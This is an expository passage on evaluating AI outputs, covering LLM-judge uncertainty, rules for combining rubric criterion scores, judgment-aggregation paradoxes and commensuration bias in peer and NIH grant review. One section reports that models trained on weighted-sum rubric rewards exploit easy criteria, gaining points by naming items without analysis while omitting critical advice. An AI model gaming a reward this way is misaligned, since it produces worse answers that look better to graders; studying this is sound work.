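Stated confidence was just as unhelpful in an experiment with invented dice, where Lail knew the true odds. The judge reported an average confidence of 91 when it had no information about a die's bias, and 0.4 when it was told only that the die was weighted. Its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

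Lail's paper separates the two kinds of uncertainty with a formula:

uncertainty about the next label = expected disagreement among people + ignorance of how people divide

The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance between two answers. If an evaluator knows that people split evenly, the whole bit comes from disagreement, and collecting more labels will not reduce it. If everyone gives the same answer but the evaluator has no idea which, the whole bit comes from ignorance, and one label removes it. The evaluator forecasts 50–50 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the forecast alone.

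To estimate the two parts, Lail treats the judge's forecast as worth a certain number of human labels, learned from items that people have already labelled. That number was about five for the sentence pairs, so a forecast of 80% "yes" counts as four "yes" labels and one "no". If two people then answer "no", there are four "yes" labels and three "no", and the estimate drops to 57%. Adding more human labels reduces the ignorance but not the disagreement.

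Lail used these estimates to choose which tenth of the sentence pairs should get another human label. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error in total, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty, which wastes labels on pairs already known to divide people. But choosing the pairs with the fewest human labels removed 14.3, too close to 15.0 to tell the two methods apart. The judge's forecasts were about equally trustworthy for every pair, so the number of labels already collected was nearly all that mattered. When no item has any human labels yet, that rule can't rank the items, and an evaluator should start by giving a random sample of outputs to several people.

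## Combining criterion scores into one decision

If an evaluator has to pick a winner, collecting separate criterion scores from people or an LLM judge only postpones the loss of information. The evaluator still has to combine those scores into one decision, and different rules for combining them can produce different winners.

### Five rules and three answers

Suppose a rater scores three answers to a medical question from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The last three columns combine the scores in different ways.

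| Answer | Accuracy | Safety | Clarity | Equal weights | Safety counts triple | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 2 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in the table, returns the total to the original scale. P wins with equal weights, but the order reverses when safety counts triple. Both versions are compensatory rules because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses a weighted sum of pass-or-fail criteria, adding up the weights of the criteria that a report meets and dividing by the total weight.

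The minimum rule ranks each answer by its lowest score, so Q wins. A conjunctive rule requires an answer to reach a set threshold on every criterion. Only Q passes at a threshold of 3, but all three answers pass at 2, so the evaluator would then need another rule to choose among them.

Pareto dominance ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of these three answers dominates another, though Q would dominate a fourth answer with scores of 4, 3 and 3. People who disagree about weights can all accept a ranking by dominance, but the rule often gives no ranking. If scores are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two answers dominates the other is 50% with two criteria and 3% with six.

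The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, lies between the average and the minimum. It cuts P's lead over Q from 0.33 to 0.05. *AdaRubric* (2026) offers a weighted mean, a geometric mean or a minimum for combining an AI agent's scores across the steps of a task, and recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks. But it then combines the criteria with a weighted sum, so a high score on one criterion can still offset a disastrous step on another.

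### How easy criteria can hide a critical failure

Compensation is risky when a rubric contains many easy criteria and one critical one. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 90%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how models trained on weighted sums exploit this weakness. It proposes grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. With two groups of five, the answer without the ambulance would score 50%. Credit for one group can still make up for failing another, but meeting some criteria within a group can no longer make up for missing others.

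The paper tested these rules by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the score changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria counted only in groups, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by just 0.8. Many answers may already have failed the group that contained the advice, so deleting it could not lower their scores further. When each group also had a condition that cancelled its credit, such as delaying urgent care, deleting the advice lowered the score by 2.2.

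### Pooling raters before or after combining criteria

With several raters, the evaluator has to combine scores across both raters and criteria, and the order can matter. Suppose one rater gives an answer 5 for accuracy and 1 for concision, and another gives it 1 for accuracy and 5 for concision.

| Rule | Average the raters first | Combine each rater's criteria first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for both raters | 3 | 3 |
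| Minimum | 3 | 1 |
| Each rater's own weights | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, the first rater counts only accuracy and the second counts only concision, so both give the answer an overall score of 5. Averaging their scores on each criterion first produces a 3 for both criteria, and no choice of weights can then produce a 5.

When all raters use the same weights and score every criterion, a weighted sum gives the same result whether the raters' scores are averaged before or after the criteria are combined, because the order of addition doesn't matter. With the minimum, averaging the raters first can raise the result but never lower it, because one rater's high score on a criterion can offset another's low score before the minimum is taken.

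The same problem can reverse a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

| Rater | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer passes if the evaluator takes a majority vote on each criterion and then applies the rule, but it fails by two votes to one if each rater applies the rule and the evaluator counts the verdicts. This happens even though no rater has reasoned inconsistently.

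With three criteria, an answer can win a majority on every criterion even though all the raters reject it overall. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three employees deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the device works, and the third doubts that they can afford to give up the pay rise. All three vote against buying the device, yet two of the three accept each condition for buying it.

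### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges apply a legal doctrine together. A court should find a defendant liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three judges vote like the raters above, separate majorities find that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

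Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that neither way of counting is always better. They recommend that judges discuss the case and then take a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges should consider, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences are. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, observes that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution.

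An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the votes, so that nobody can pick the one that favours a preferred model. The choice depends partly on which mistakes matter most. Suppose three raters each judge every criterion correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Type of answer | Error | Vote on each criterion | Vote on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | Wrongly rejected | 5.5% | 9.5% |
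| Exactly one fault | Wrongly accepted | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on each criterion does more good by saving good answers than harm by letting through faulty ones, unless faulty answers are far more common or accepting one is far worse than rejecting a good one. But neither method replaces investigation. If rater B noticed a real danger that A and C missed, the evaluator should reject the answer whatever the vote.

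### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

A different voting method would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining yes-or-no judgments can always satisfy three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the people who hold the judgments doesn't change the result.
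- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each statement depends only on individuals' judgments of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The group's judgments must also be complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people judging at least two separate statements and their combination, such as "accurate", "safe" and "both accurate and safe".

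The three raters above show why. Two of them accept "accurate", two accept "safe" and two accept "not both accurate and safe". Because each statement has equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept both "not accurate" and "both accurate and safe", which contradict each other.

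Each way out gives up one of the requirements:

| Requirement given up | What the evaluator can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Use majority votes only when raters' views fit a suitable pattern | They may not fit it |
| Anonymity | Let one person decide | Other raters may have no influence |
| Systematicity | Vote on the criteria and derive the verdict | The result can overrule most raters' verdicts |
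| Completeness | Accept only statements with very strong support | Many outputs remain undecided |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Keep all three majority votes | The votes cannot guide a decision |

For the first way out, List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proposes a pattern called unidimensional alignment. The raters must be able to stand in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of raters, the majority then always agrees with the middle rater, whose judgments are consistent. Our three raters don't fit this pattern. The order B, A, C works for accuracy and safety but not for acceptability, because only A, in the middle, finds the answer acceptable.

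Giving up completeness suits evaluators better than most groups, because an evaluator can often send an undecided output to another reviewer. List and Pettit report that, with k statements, a group avoids contradictions if it accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. For accuracy, safety and the verdict, the required support is more than two-thirds, so a panel of three must be unanimous. With ten criteria and a verdict, it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, which would leave more outputs undecided and require a lot of extra reviewing time.

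Using different rules for different statements does not help if the group still judges each statement separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that, for sets of statements like these, the only such methods that respect unanimous judgments are dictatorships, in which one person's judgments always prevail. These theorems cover yes-or-no judgments, so they don't rule out averaging numerical scores with shared weights, where the order of pooling makes no difference.

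### Why a heavy weight may have little effect

Shared weights can still mislead, because a criterion's influence on a ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. If an evaluator gives safety 70% of the weight and style 30%, style can determine the ranking when the safety scores are nearly identical.

| Answer | Safety | Style | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.7 | 5 | 4.79 |
| Y | 4.8 | 3 | 4.26 |
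| Z | 4.9 | 1 | 3.73 |

The final ranking matches the ranking by style and is the reverse of the ranking by safety. Safety scores differ by at most 0.2 points, which changes the total by at most 0.14, while differences in style change it by up to 1.2.

Psychometricians measure this influence with the effective weight:

effective weight = covariance of the weighted criterion score with the total / variance of the total

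The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In this example, the effective weights are −13% for safety and 113% for style. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) object in *Ratings and rankings* that a negative value cannot be a share of the variation. They instead measure how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one criterion were held constant.

They illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total and the other two for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, an arithmetic slip.)

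The dean could standardise the scores by dividing each by its standard deviation, but correlations between the criteria would still affect how much each one influences the total. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, holding publications constant would remove 23% of the variance in the total, compared with 66% for either of the others. Similarly, if a rubric has separate criteria for "well organised" and "easy to follow" and the two nearly always agree, clarity in effect counts twice.

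In published rankings, too, a component's stated weight can differ from its actual influence. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the teacher-student ratio had a stated weight of 20%, but only 9% of the total influence by Paruolo and colleagues' measure. The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy three times the weight of enrolment in education, yet both had about the same influence. Its four components were so strongly correlated that the researchers call the weights "little more than cosmetic". For four of the five weighted-sum indices they studied, no set of positive weights could have given the components their stated importance.

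A small effective weight is sometimes appropriate. If all the answers are safe, safety shouldn't decide which is best. In the example above, a fourth answer with 1 for safety and 5 for style would still come last, with a combined score of 2.2. The evaluator should check the effective weights again whenever the set of models changes.

#### Why equalising the influence can backfire

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an LLM judge's scores for separate criteria. It defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. If the gain is 6 for accuracy and 2 for tone, accuracy counts three times as much as tone even when their weights are equal. Rescaling the scores can make the combined score less reliable if small differences are mostly noise.

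The researchers used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gain, then checked how often the judge correctly ranked a whole group of answers by the number of criteria each one met. For the model Mistral-7B, the share of correctly ranked groups fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing a criterion's score by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting how far any criterion could separate two answers worked better than the other methods they compared.

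Rescaling scores within a group of answers can also hide a failure they all share. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales scores because an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. But it warns that rescaling could give an answer full credit even when every answer in the group fails an essential criterion. An evaluator who rescales scores should therefore apply any safety threshold to the original scores.

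### Dawes's case for equal weights

Evaluators often choose equal weights for lack of anything better. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reports that rubric-based LLM judges typically use them, and criticizes the practice because a doubtful judgment then counts as much as a confident one. Dawes gives a stronger reason to use equal weights. In the five studies described earlier, they predicted outcomes better than the human judges did, and sometimes better than weights fitted to data.

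Equally weighted scores correlated at 0.60 with students' grades and 0.48 with later faculty ratings. Scores using weights fitted to some cases and tested on others correlated at only 0.57 and 0.38. Fitted weights did better at telling neurosis from psychosis, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. That task had 861 patients and 11 test scores, while the study of grades had only 90 students and 10 measures. Dawes recommends having 15 or 20 cases per criterion before relying on fitted weights. By that rule, a six-criterion rubric would need 90 to 120 outputs with known outcomes, or at least past decisions, to fit the weights.

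Equal weights work well because moderate changes in weights often have little effect on the ranking. If two criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, doubling the weight of one gives totals that correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the other. This correlation rises to 0.93 if the criteria correlate at 0.5, but falls to 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5, as detail and concision might. The choice of weights then matters much more.

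Dawes's argument also requires the evaluator to standardise the scores and use relevant criteria. A higher score on each criterion must always point towards a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly found that, with LLM judges, neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved accuracy when the criteria and the judgments on them were fixed.

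Equal weights can also help when people cannot agree on priorities. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers named stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, but could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The winning bullet beat the standard one on all three criteria, and the city council accepted it.

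However, the two measures of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted harm twice. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were undominated on stopping power and harm, and that any weights would have selected one of those eight. The weights still determined which of the eight was selected, and so how much stopping power to give up for less harm.

### When one failure should be decisive

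Critics of Dawes's work objected that correlations ignore how much harm different mistakes do. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places needs the best applicants, so a good ranking is enough. This reply is weaker for an evaluator deciding whether to release a medical chatbot, because even the highest-ranked model may be too dangerous to use.

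Two total scores can also correlate almost perfectly when one of them leaves out a rare but serious failure. Suppose answers are scored on ten independent criteria. Half of all answers meet each of the first nine, and 99.5% meet the tenth, safety. Equally weighted totals with and without safety correlate at 0.999, so leaving it out would hardly change the ranking, even though one answer in 200 is unsafe.

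A better rule for such cases is to reject any output that fails a decisive criterion and rank the rest by a weighted sum. If safety must score at least 3 in the first example, P drops out, and Q beats R with equal weights. The evaluator should keep the list of decisive criteria short, because each one adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a good output. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good outputs on each criterion, and these errors are independent, ten decisive criteria would reject 40% of the outputs that meet them all, while two would reject about 10%. A second rater can check the rejected outputs and restore many of the good ones.

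## How paper and grant reviewers weigh criteria

Journals, conferences and research funders often have no published weights or list of decisive criteria that anyone could inspect. Each reviewer scores a submission on a few criteria, then gives an overall score by whatever rule seems right. Since the same person gives both kinds of score, researchers can compare them across thousands of reviews and estimate how much each criterion counted.

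Suppose one paper scores 9 out of 10 for novelty and 4 for soundness, and another scores 5 and 8. A reviewer who counts novelty double gives the papers 7.3 and 6 overall, while one who counts soundness double gives them 5.7 and 7. If a conference has room for only one paper, its choice depends on which reviewer it asks.

Lee (2015) named this problem in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*. Commensuration means converting different qualities into a single measure. An individual reviewer can do this unfairly because of personal quirks or prejudice about the author. Lee is more concerned with weights that work against the aims of science when many reviewers use them. In a survey Lee cites, 72% of social science editors considered new effects more important than successful replications, although replications are needed to catch false results.

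Personal quirks and shared bias need different remedies. Bringing unusual reviewers into line with the rest reduces the influence of quirks, but if most reviewers undervalue novelty, it also leads the few who don't to undervalue it too.

Lee's evidence on grants comes from 32,546 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2010. With the other criteria held constant, a one-point change in the score for approach, which covers the methods, went with a 6.7-point change in the overall score. The change for innovation was 1.4 points, so approach counted almost five times as much. Lee found the 6.7 figure awkward because the scale only runs from 1 to 9. The likely explanation is that NIH multiplies a panel's average score by ten, so the effects on the reviewers' own scale would be 0.67 points for approach and 0.14 for innovation.

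One remedy is to tell reviewers how to combine the criteria, but a sensible rule is hard to write. The AI conference AAAI 2013 told reviewers to score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and to recommend "strong accept" for any paper with a 5 or 6 on one criterion and no 1s. A paper with 6 for clarity and 2 for everything else would have qualified. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) reports that many reviewers ignored the instructions.

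### Fitting one rule to everyone's reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues propose using the reviews to estimate the rule that turns criterion scores into an overall score. They assume only that the rule is monotone, meaning that raising a criterion score never lowers the overall score. A program finds the monotone function that comes closest to all the reviewers' overall scores, then applies it to the criterion scores in each review. The result replaces the reviewer's own overall score, so each reviewer still judges how novel and how sound a paper is but no longer decides how much each quality counts.

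There are many ways to define "closest". The researchers consider a family of measures called L(p,q) loss:

loss = [sum over reviewers of (sum over that reviewer's papers of |given score − fitted score|^p)^(q/p)]^(1/q)

The number p controls how the gaps between one reviewer's given and fitted scores combine, and q controls how the reviewers' totals combine. With p = q = 1, the loss is the sum of all the gaps. Higher values give large gaps more influence.

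No outside standard shows which overall scores are right, so the researchers choose p and q by asking which values satisfy three conditions, or axioms:

- **Consensus:** if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the fitted score is the same.
- **Efficiency:** if one paper's overall scores, sorted from best to worst, are each at least as high as another's, its fitted score is at least as high too.
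- **Strategyproofness:** a reviewer cannot bring the fitted scores closer to his or her real opinion by reporting false overall scores.

Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. The table shows how the other choices fail.

| Choice | Axiom broken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q above 1 | Strategyproofness | Two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, so the fitted score is 0.5. If the first reports 2 instead, it becomes 1, that reviewer's real opinion. |
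| q = 1, p above 1 but finite | Efficiency | Three reviewers give one paper 2, 0, 0 and another 0, 1, 0. With p = 2, the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.30. |
| q = 1, p infinite | Consensus | One reviewer gives two papers 0 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1. The second paper gets 0.5, although both gave it 1. |

The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, so they disagree only about weights. With p = q = 1, each paper's fitted score is then the median of its overall scores. A reviewer whose score is already below the median cannot lower the median by reporting an even lower score. When the two middle scores differ, the method takes the lower one. In the earlier example, answer (c) had overall scores of 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, so it would get 1.

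The researchers applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. They ranked papers by the median of their new scores and selected as many as the conference had accepted. The two lists overlapped by 79.2%, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers were not on the researchers' list. Reviewers' weights don't account for all of that difference, because a conference can also consider written comments and discussion.

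The method fits one rule for the whole community. If theorists and applied researchers weigh the criteria differently for good reasons, a single rule favours the larger group. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest fitting separate rules for such groups but leave open how to do so efficiently.

### When reviewers also disagree about the criteria

In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) point out that the assumption behind the proof makes the criterion scores irrelevant. If all reviewers agree on those scores, the method returns the median overall score. The median can also miss a clear difference between papers, since one with scores of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8.

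They therefore propose a fourth axiom, consistency, which requires a strictly higher result for the second paper. Setting p and q to the same value above 1 satisfies it. With p = q = 2, for example, the result is the mean, which responds to every score, including exaggerated ones. The researchers prove that no continuous method satisfying consensus can be both consistent and strategyproof.

The more serious objection is that in real reviews, people also disagree about the criteria. All three original axioms then fail, even with p = q = 1. Consensus and efficiency hold again if the researchers reword them to account for criterion scores, but strategyproofness does not. A tiny change in one criterion score can even cause a large jump in the result. The following example has a single criterion, soundness.

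| Reviewer | Paper A: soundness, overall | Paper B: soundness, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | 6.9, 7 |
| 2 | 7, 3 | 4, 3 |
| 3 | 7, 3 | 9, 7 |

Each reviewer is consistent, but reviewer 1 gives an overall score of 7 for a soundness score of 6.9, while the other two give an overall score of 3 for a soundness score of 7. A monotone rule, which never lowers the overall score when soundness rises, cannot match both. The best-fitting rule follows the majority and lowers reviewer 1's overall score for paper B to 3. Paper B's new scores are then 3, 3 and 7, with a median of 3. If reviewer 1 raises the soundness score from 6.9 to 7.1, the conflict disappears. Paper B's new scores are then 7, 3 and 7, with a median of 7.

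Whole-number scales rule out changes this small, and each reviewer has less influence over the fitted rule when there are many reviews. IJCAI's five ten-point criteria allow 100,000 combinations of scores, far more than its 9,197 reviews could cover, while a form with three four-point criteria allows only 64. A reviewer could still raise a favourite paper's criterion scores even if the rule were perfectly stable. Noothigattu and colleagues' definition of strategyproofness covers only false overall scores.

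Barceló and colleagues also sketch a method that fits a weighted sum to each reviewer and then merges the weights. It avoids the jumps, but it can change a paper's score even when all reviewers agree completely about the paper. They question whether anyone should use the original method in practice. Using it to find unusual reviews is safer than using it to replace scores automatically, because a person can then read the review and find out why the overall score departs from the criteria. The organisers of AAAI 2022 used it to identify reviews with significant commensuration bias.

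### Why weighted sums can misread reviewers

Most researchers who study reviewers' priorities fit a weighted sum and read the weights as measures of importance. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show that this can mislead when reviewers use another kind of rule. Suppose reviewers give a paper 1 if it is both novel and sound, and 0 otherwise, a rule that treats the two criteria identically. If the sample contains 10 papers that are both, 10 that are only novel, 2 that are only sound and 10 that are neither, ordinary linear regression gives novelty a weight of 0.25 and soundness a weight of 0.75. The weights differ only because the sample contains fewer papers that are only sound than papers that are only novel.

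Kitch and Shah also prove that, for some monotone rules, no amount of data removes the error of a weighted sum, even if the model can transform the scores and multiply criteria together. They describe the worst case as equivalent to random guessing up to a constant factor, but that factor may be very small. The proof shows only that the mean squared error is at least 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an error of that size is a typical miss of less than 1% of the scale. The actual worst-case error could be larger, but results from real reviews are better evidence of how much the choice of model matters.

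Their own method, based on isotonic (monotone) regression, minimises this quantity:

average squared error + λ × average squared distance from the nearest weighted sum

The function can take any monotone shape when λ is zero but has to be a weighted sum when λ is infinite. The program tries 20 values of λ on three-quarters of the reviews, keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter, and refits the function to all the data. Kitch and Shah aim to estimate the community's typical rule as accurately as possible, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues chose their loss to satisfy axioms.

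They tested the method on hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, where guests rate six qualities and their overall stay. Compared with a weighted sum, it reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by 8% to 12%. It removed 54% to 69% of the error that a better monotone rule could remove. The second figure is larger because most of the error came from guests who gave the same six ratings but different overall ratings, and no rule based only on those six ratings can remove that error. With the other qualities at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference, but raising it from four to five made almost none.

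### What counted at ICLR 2026

Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Reviewers scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

Contribution predicted the overall rating best, accounting for 47% of the predictive power of the three scores, followed by soundness and then presentation. The researchers calculated this share with Shapley values, which measure how much adding a criterion improves the prediction, averaged over every order in which the criteria could be added.

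Contribution could be the best predictor even if reviewers don't decide about it first and then give it the most weight. It is the vaguest of the three criteria and the closest to an overall verdict, so a reviewer who likes a paper may choose a contribution score to match, as some of the markers Sadler describes do with grades.

Of the versions of the model tested, a weighted sum predicted held-out ratings worst and the most flexible version predicted them best. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the paper's other criteria scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. Better presentation, for example, raised the overall rating more when the paper was already strong.

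The researchers define the commensuration bias of a review as the distance between its overall rating and the rating that the fitted function gives for its criterion scores. The median distance was about 0.8 points and the mean 0.9. In 1% of reviews, the distance was more than 3 points.

Some of this distance comes from the review form. The fitted function can return 5, but a reviewer has to choose 4 or 6, at least 1 point away. If the fitted ratings were spread evenly between the permitted ones, reviewers who followed the rule perfectly would still be 0.5 points away on average. The four-point criteria are also coarse, so one reviewer's 3 for contribution may mean "just good enough" and another's "nearly excellent", and their overall ratings can reasonably differ.

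To estimate the effect on decisions, Kitch and Shah use a simplified model in which the conference accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average overall ratings. They then replace every overall rating with the one implied by the reviewer's criterion scores and select papers again. Nearly 16% of decisions change, or about 3,000 of the 18,789 papers that received a decision. If the number of acceptances stays the same, half of the changes are new acceptances and half are new rejections, so about 28% of the papers accepted the first time are rejected the second time.

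Real area chairs, the senior reviewers who make the decisions, don't simply follow averages, so the estimate does not describe what happened at ICLR. Many papers are also so close to the threshold that a small change can reverse the decision. In the same model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a rating by a single level. The 16% also includes changes caused by rounding and by merits that the three criteria leave out. Kitch and Shah accept that a reviewer can have a good reason to depart from the fitted rule. Their result shows that acceptance is sensitive to how reviewers turn criteria into a rating, but not that the new decisions would be better.

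#### Human and LLM reviewers

Kitch and Shah used the same method to compare people with language models. They took about 27,900 reviews of ICLR 2024 papers from each of three groups (people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) and fitted a rule to each group. The first row of the table shows the squared error that remains under the best monotone rule for each group, so a lower figure means a more consistent link between criteria and overall rating. The second row shows the average squared difference between each model's rule and the human one.

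| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that no monotone rule removes | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Difference from the human rule | 0.97 | 5.16 | – |

For the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's rule typically differed from the human rule by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, and Llama's by about 2.3. One model was, unsurprisingly, more consistent than thousands of people with different priorities, but Llama was almost as inconsistent as all the human reviewers together. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a single LLM judge will weigh the criteria consistently.

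GPT-4o's low figure calls for some caution because the model used a narrower range of criterion scores than people did, which may have made its overall ratings easier to predict. Both models date from 2024, and Kitch and Shah present the comparison as a case study, not as a general finding about LLM reviewers.

### How NIH came to score criteria

NIH has changed how its reviewers score grant applications several times. In the mid-1990s, they gave each application one overall score, from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. NIH acknowledged that this score didn't show what the panel thought of a project's significance separately from its methods. A 1994 government audit had also criticised panels for using unwritten criteria, especially a demand for preliminary data.

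NIH's *Report of the Committee on Rating of Grant Applications* (1996) recommended that reviewers stop giving an overall score and instead score significance, approach and feasibility separately. If NIH needed a single number, it would calculate one with the same formula for every application, preferably the average of the three scores. Before averaging, it would adjust each reviewer's scores so that harsh and generous reviewers had equal influence. The plan would have kept differences in how reviewers weighted the criteria from affecting the total.

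Scientists and officials disliked criterion scores. NIH's *Peer Review Oversight Group (PROG) on the Rating of Grant Applications (RGA)* records little enthusiasm for them after pilot tests in 1996, and NIH kept the overall score. According to NIH's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Peer Review Oversight Group (PROG)* (1997), many scientists feared that a formula would take away reviewers' autonomy. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, introduced five criteria for reviewers to discuss: significance, approach, innovation, investigator and environment. Reviewers did not score these separately, and the importance of each criterion could vary from one application to another.

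*The Nonuse of Psychological Research at Two Federal Agencies* criticises NIH and the National Science Foundation for neither following nor testing suggestions from research on judgment. Arkes and colleagues later provided some of the missing evidence through experiments at scientific conventions.

NIH introduced criterion scores in May 2009, along with a nine-point scale on which 1 is best (NIH, 2011). Usually three reviewers scored each application on the five criteria and gave it an overall impact score, weighing the criteria as they saw fit. NIH averaged these preliminary overall scores to decide which applications, roughly half, a full panel would discuss. Applicants could now see where reviewers found weaknesses, but not how much weight they gave each criterion.

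The current system, the simplified review framework, applies to applications due from 25 January 2025. It groups the five criteria into three factors, which NIH (2025) summarises as questions:

| Factor | Question | How reviewers rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (significance and innovation) | Should it be done? | 1 to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility (approach) | Can it be done well? | 1 to 9 |
| Expertise and resources (investigator and environment) | Are they in place? | Sufficient or not |

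Reviewers still give an overall impact score, and NIH tells them to consider all three factors. The University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* explains that the third factor is no longer scored from 1 to 9 because reviewers went easy on famous names and gave unknown applicants extra scrutiny. CAIRIBU's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* (2025), a guide for urology researchers, still described this system in December 2025.

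NIH has also limited how far good methods can make up for an unimportant question. The editing company EditFast's page *Grant Writers Editing and Proofreading Services* quotes a rule from NIH's reviewer guide that the importance score should cap the overall score. A project with 5 for importance and 1 for rigor would average 3, but the rule would allow it no better than 5. The rule is only partly compensatory, because excellent importance can still offset weak methods. It responds directly to the heavy weight reviewers had given to approach.

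### Where the racial gap in grant scores appears

Scoring each criterion separately might also reduce prejudice by directing reviewers' attention to merit. In *NIH peer review*, Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) examined applications from 2014 to 2016, when reviewers scored five criteria. NIH funded 10.2% of applications from Black applicants and 18.5% of those from white applicants.

The researchers compared 890 applications from Black scientists with 1,676 from white scientists, matched on field, career stage, gender and five other characteristics. Black applicants' preliminary overall scores were 0.47 points worse on average. A difference of 0.3 points near the funding threshold could move an application from the 15th percentile to the 20th.

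When the researchers compared applications with the same criterion scores, the gap almost disappeared, falling to 0.01 points. The criterion scores also explained most of the other variation in overall scores. Approach had the largest weight, 0.60, followed by significance at 0.26 and innovation at 0.13. Investigator and environment each had weights below 0.06.

Reviewers gave the approach criterion slightly more weight for Black applicants, at 0.64, which hurt those who scored poorly on it. But smaller differences on other criteria partly offset this, and the net effect on an application's overall score rarely reached 0.1 points. The gap in overall scores therefore came from the criterion scores rather than the weighting. Black applicants scored worse on average on all five criteria, even after matching.

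Prejudice could lower the criterion scores, but so could differences in research topics, mentoring and earlier opportunities, and these results cannot distinguish between those causes. The results also do not prove that reviewers form their criterion scores before their overall score. If a biased overall impression shaped the criterion scores (a halo effect), the statistics would be the same, so asking for criterion scores does not by itself protect applicants from bias.

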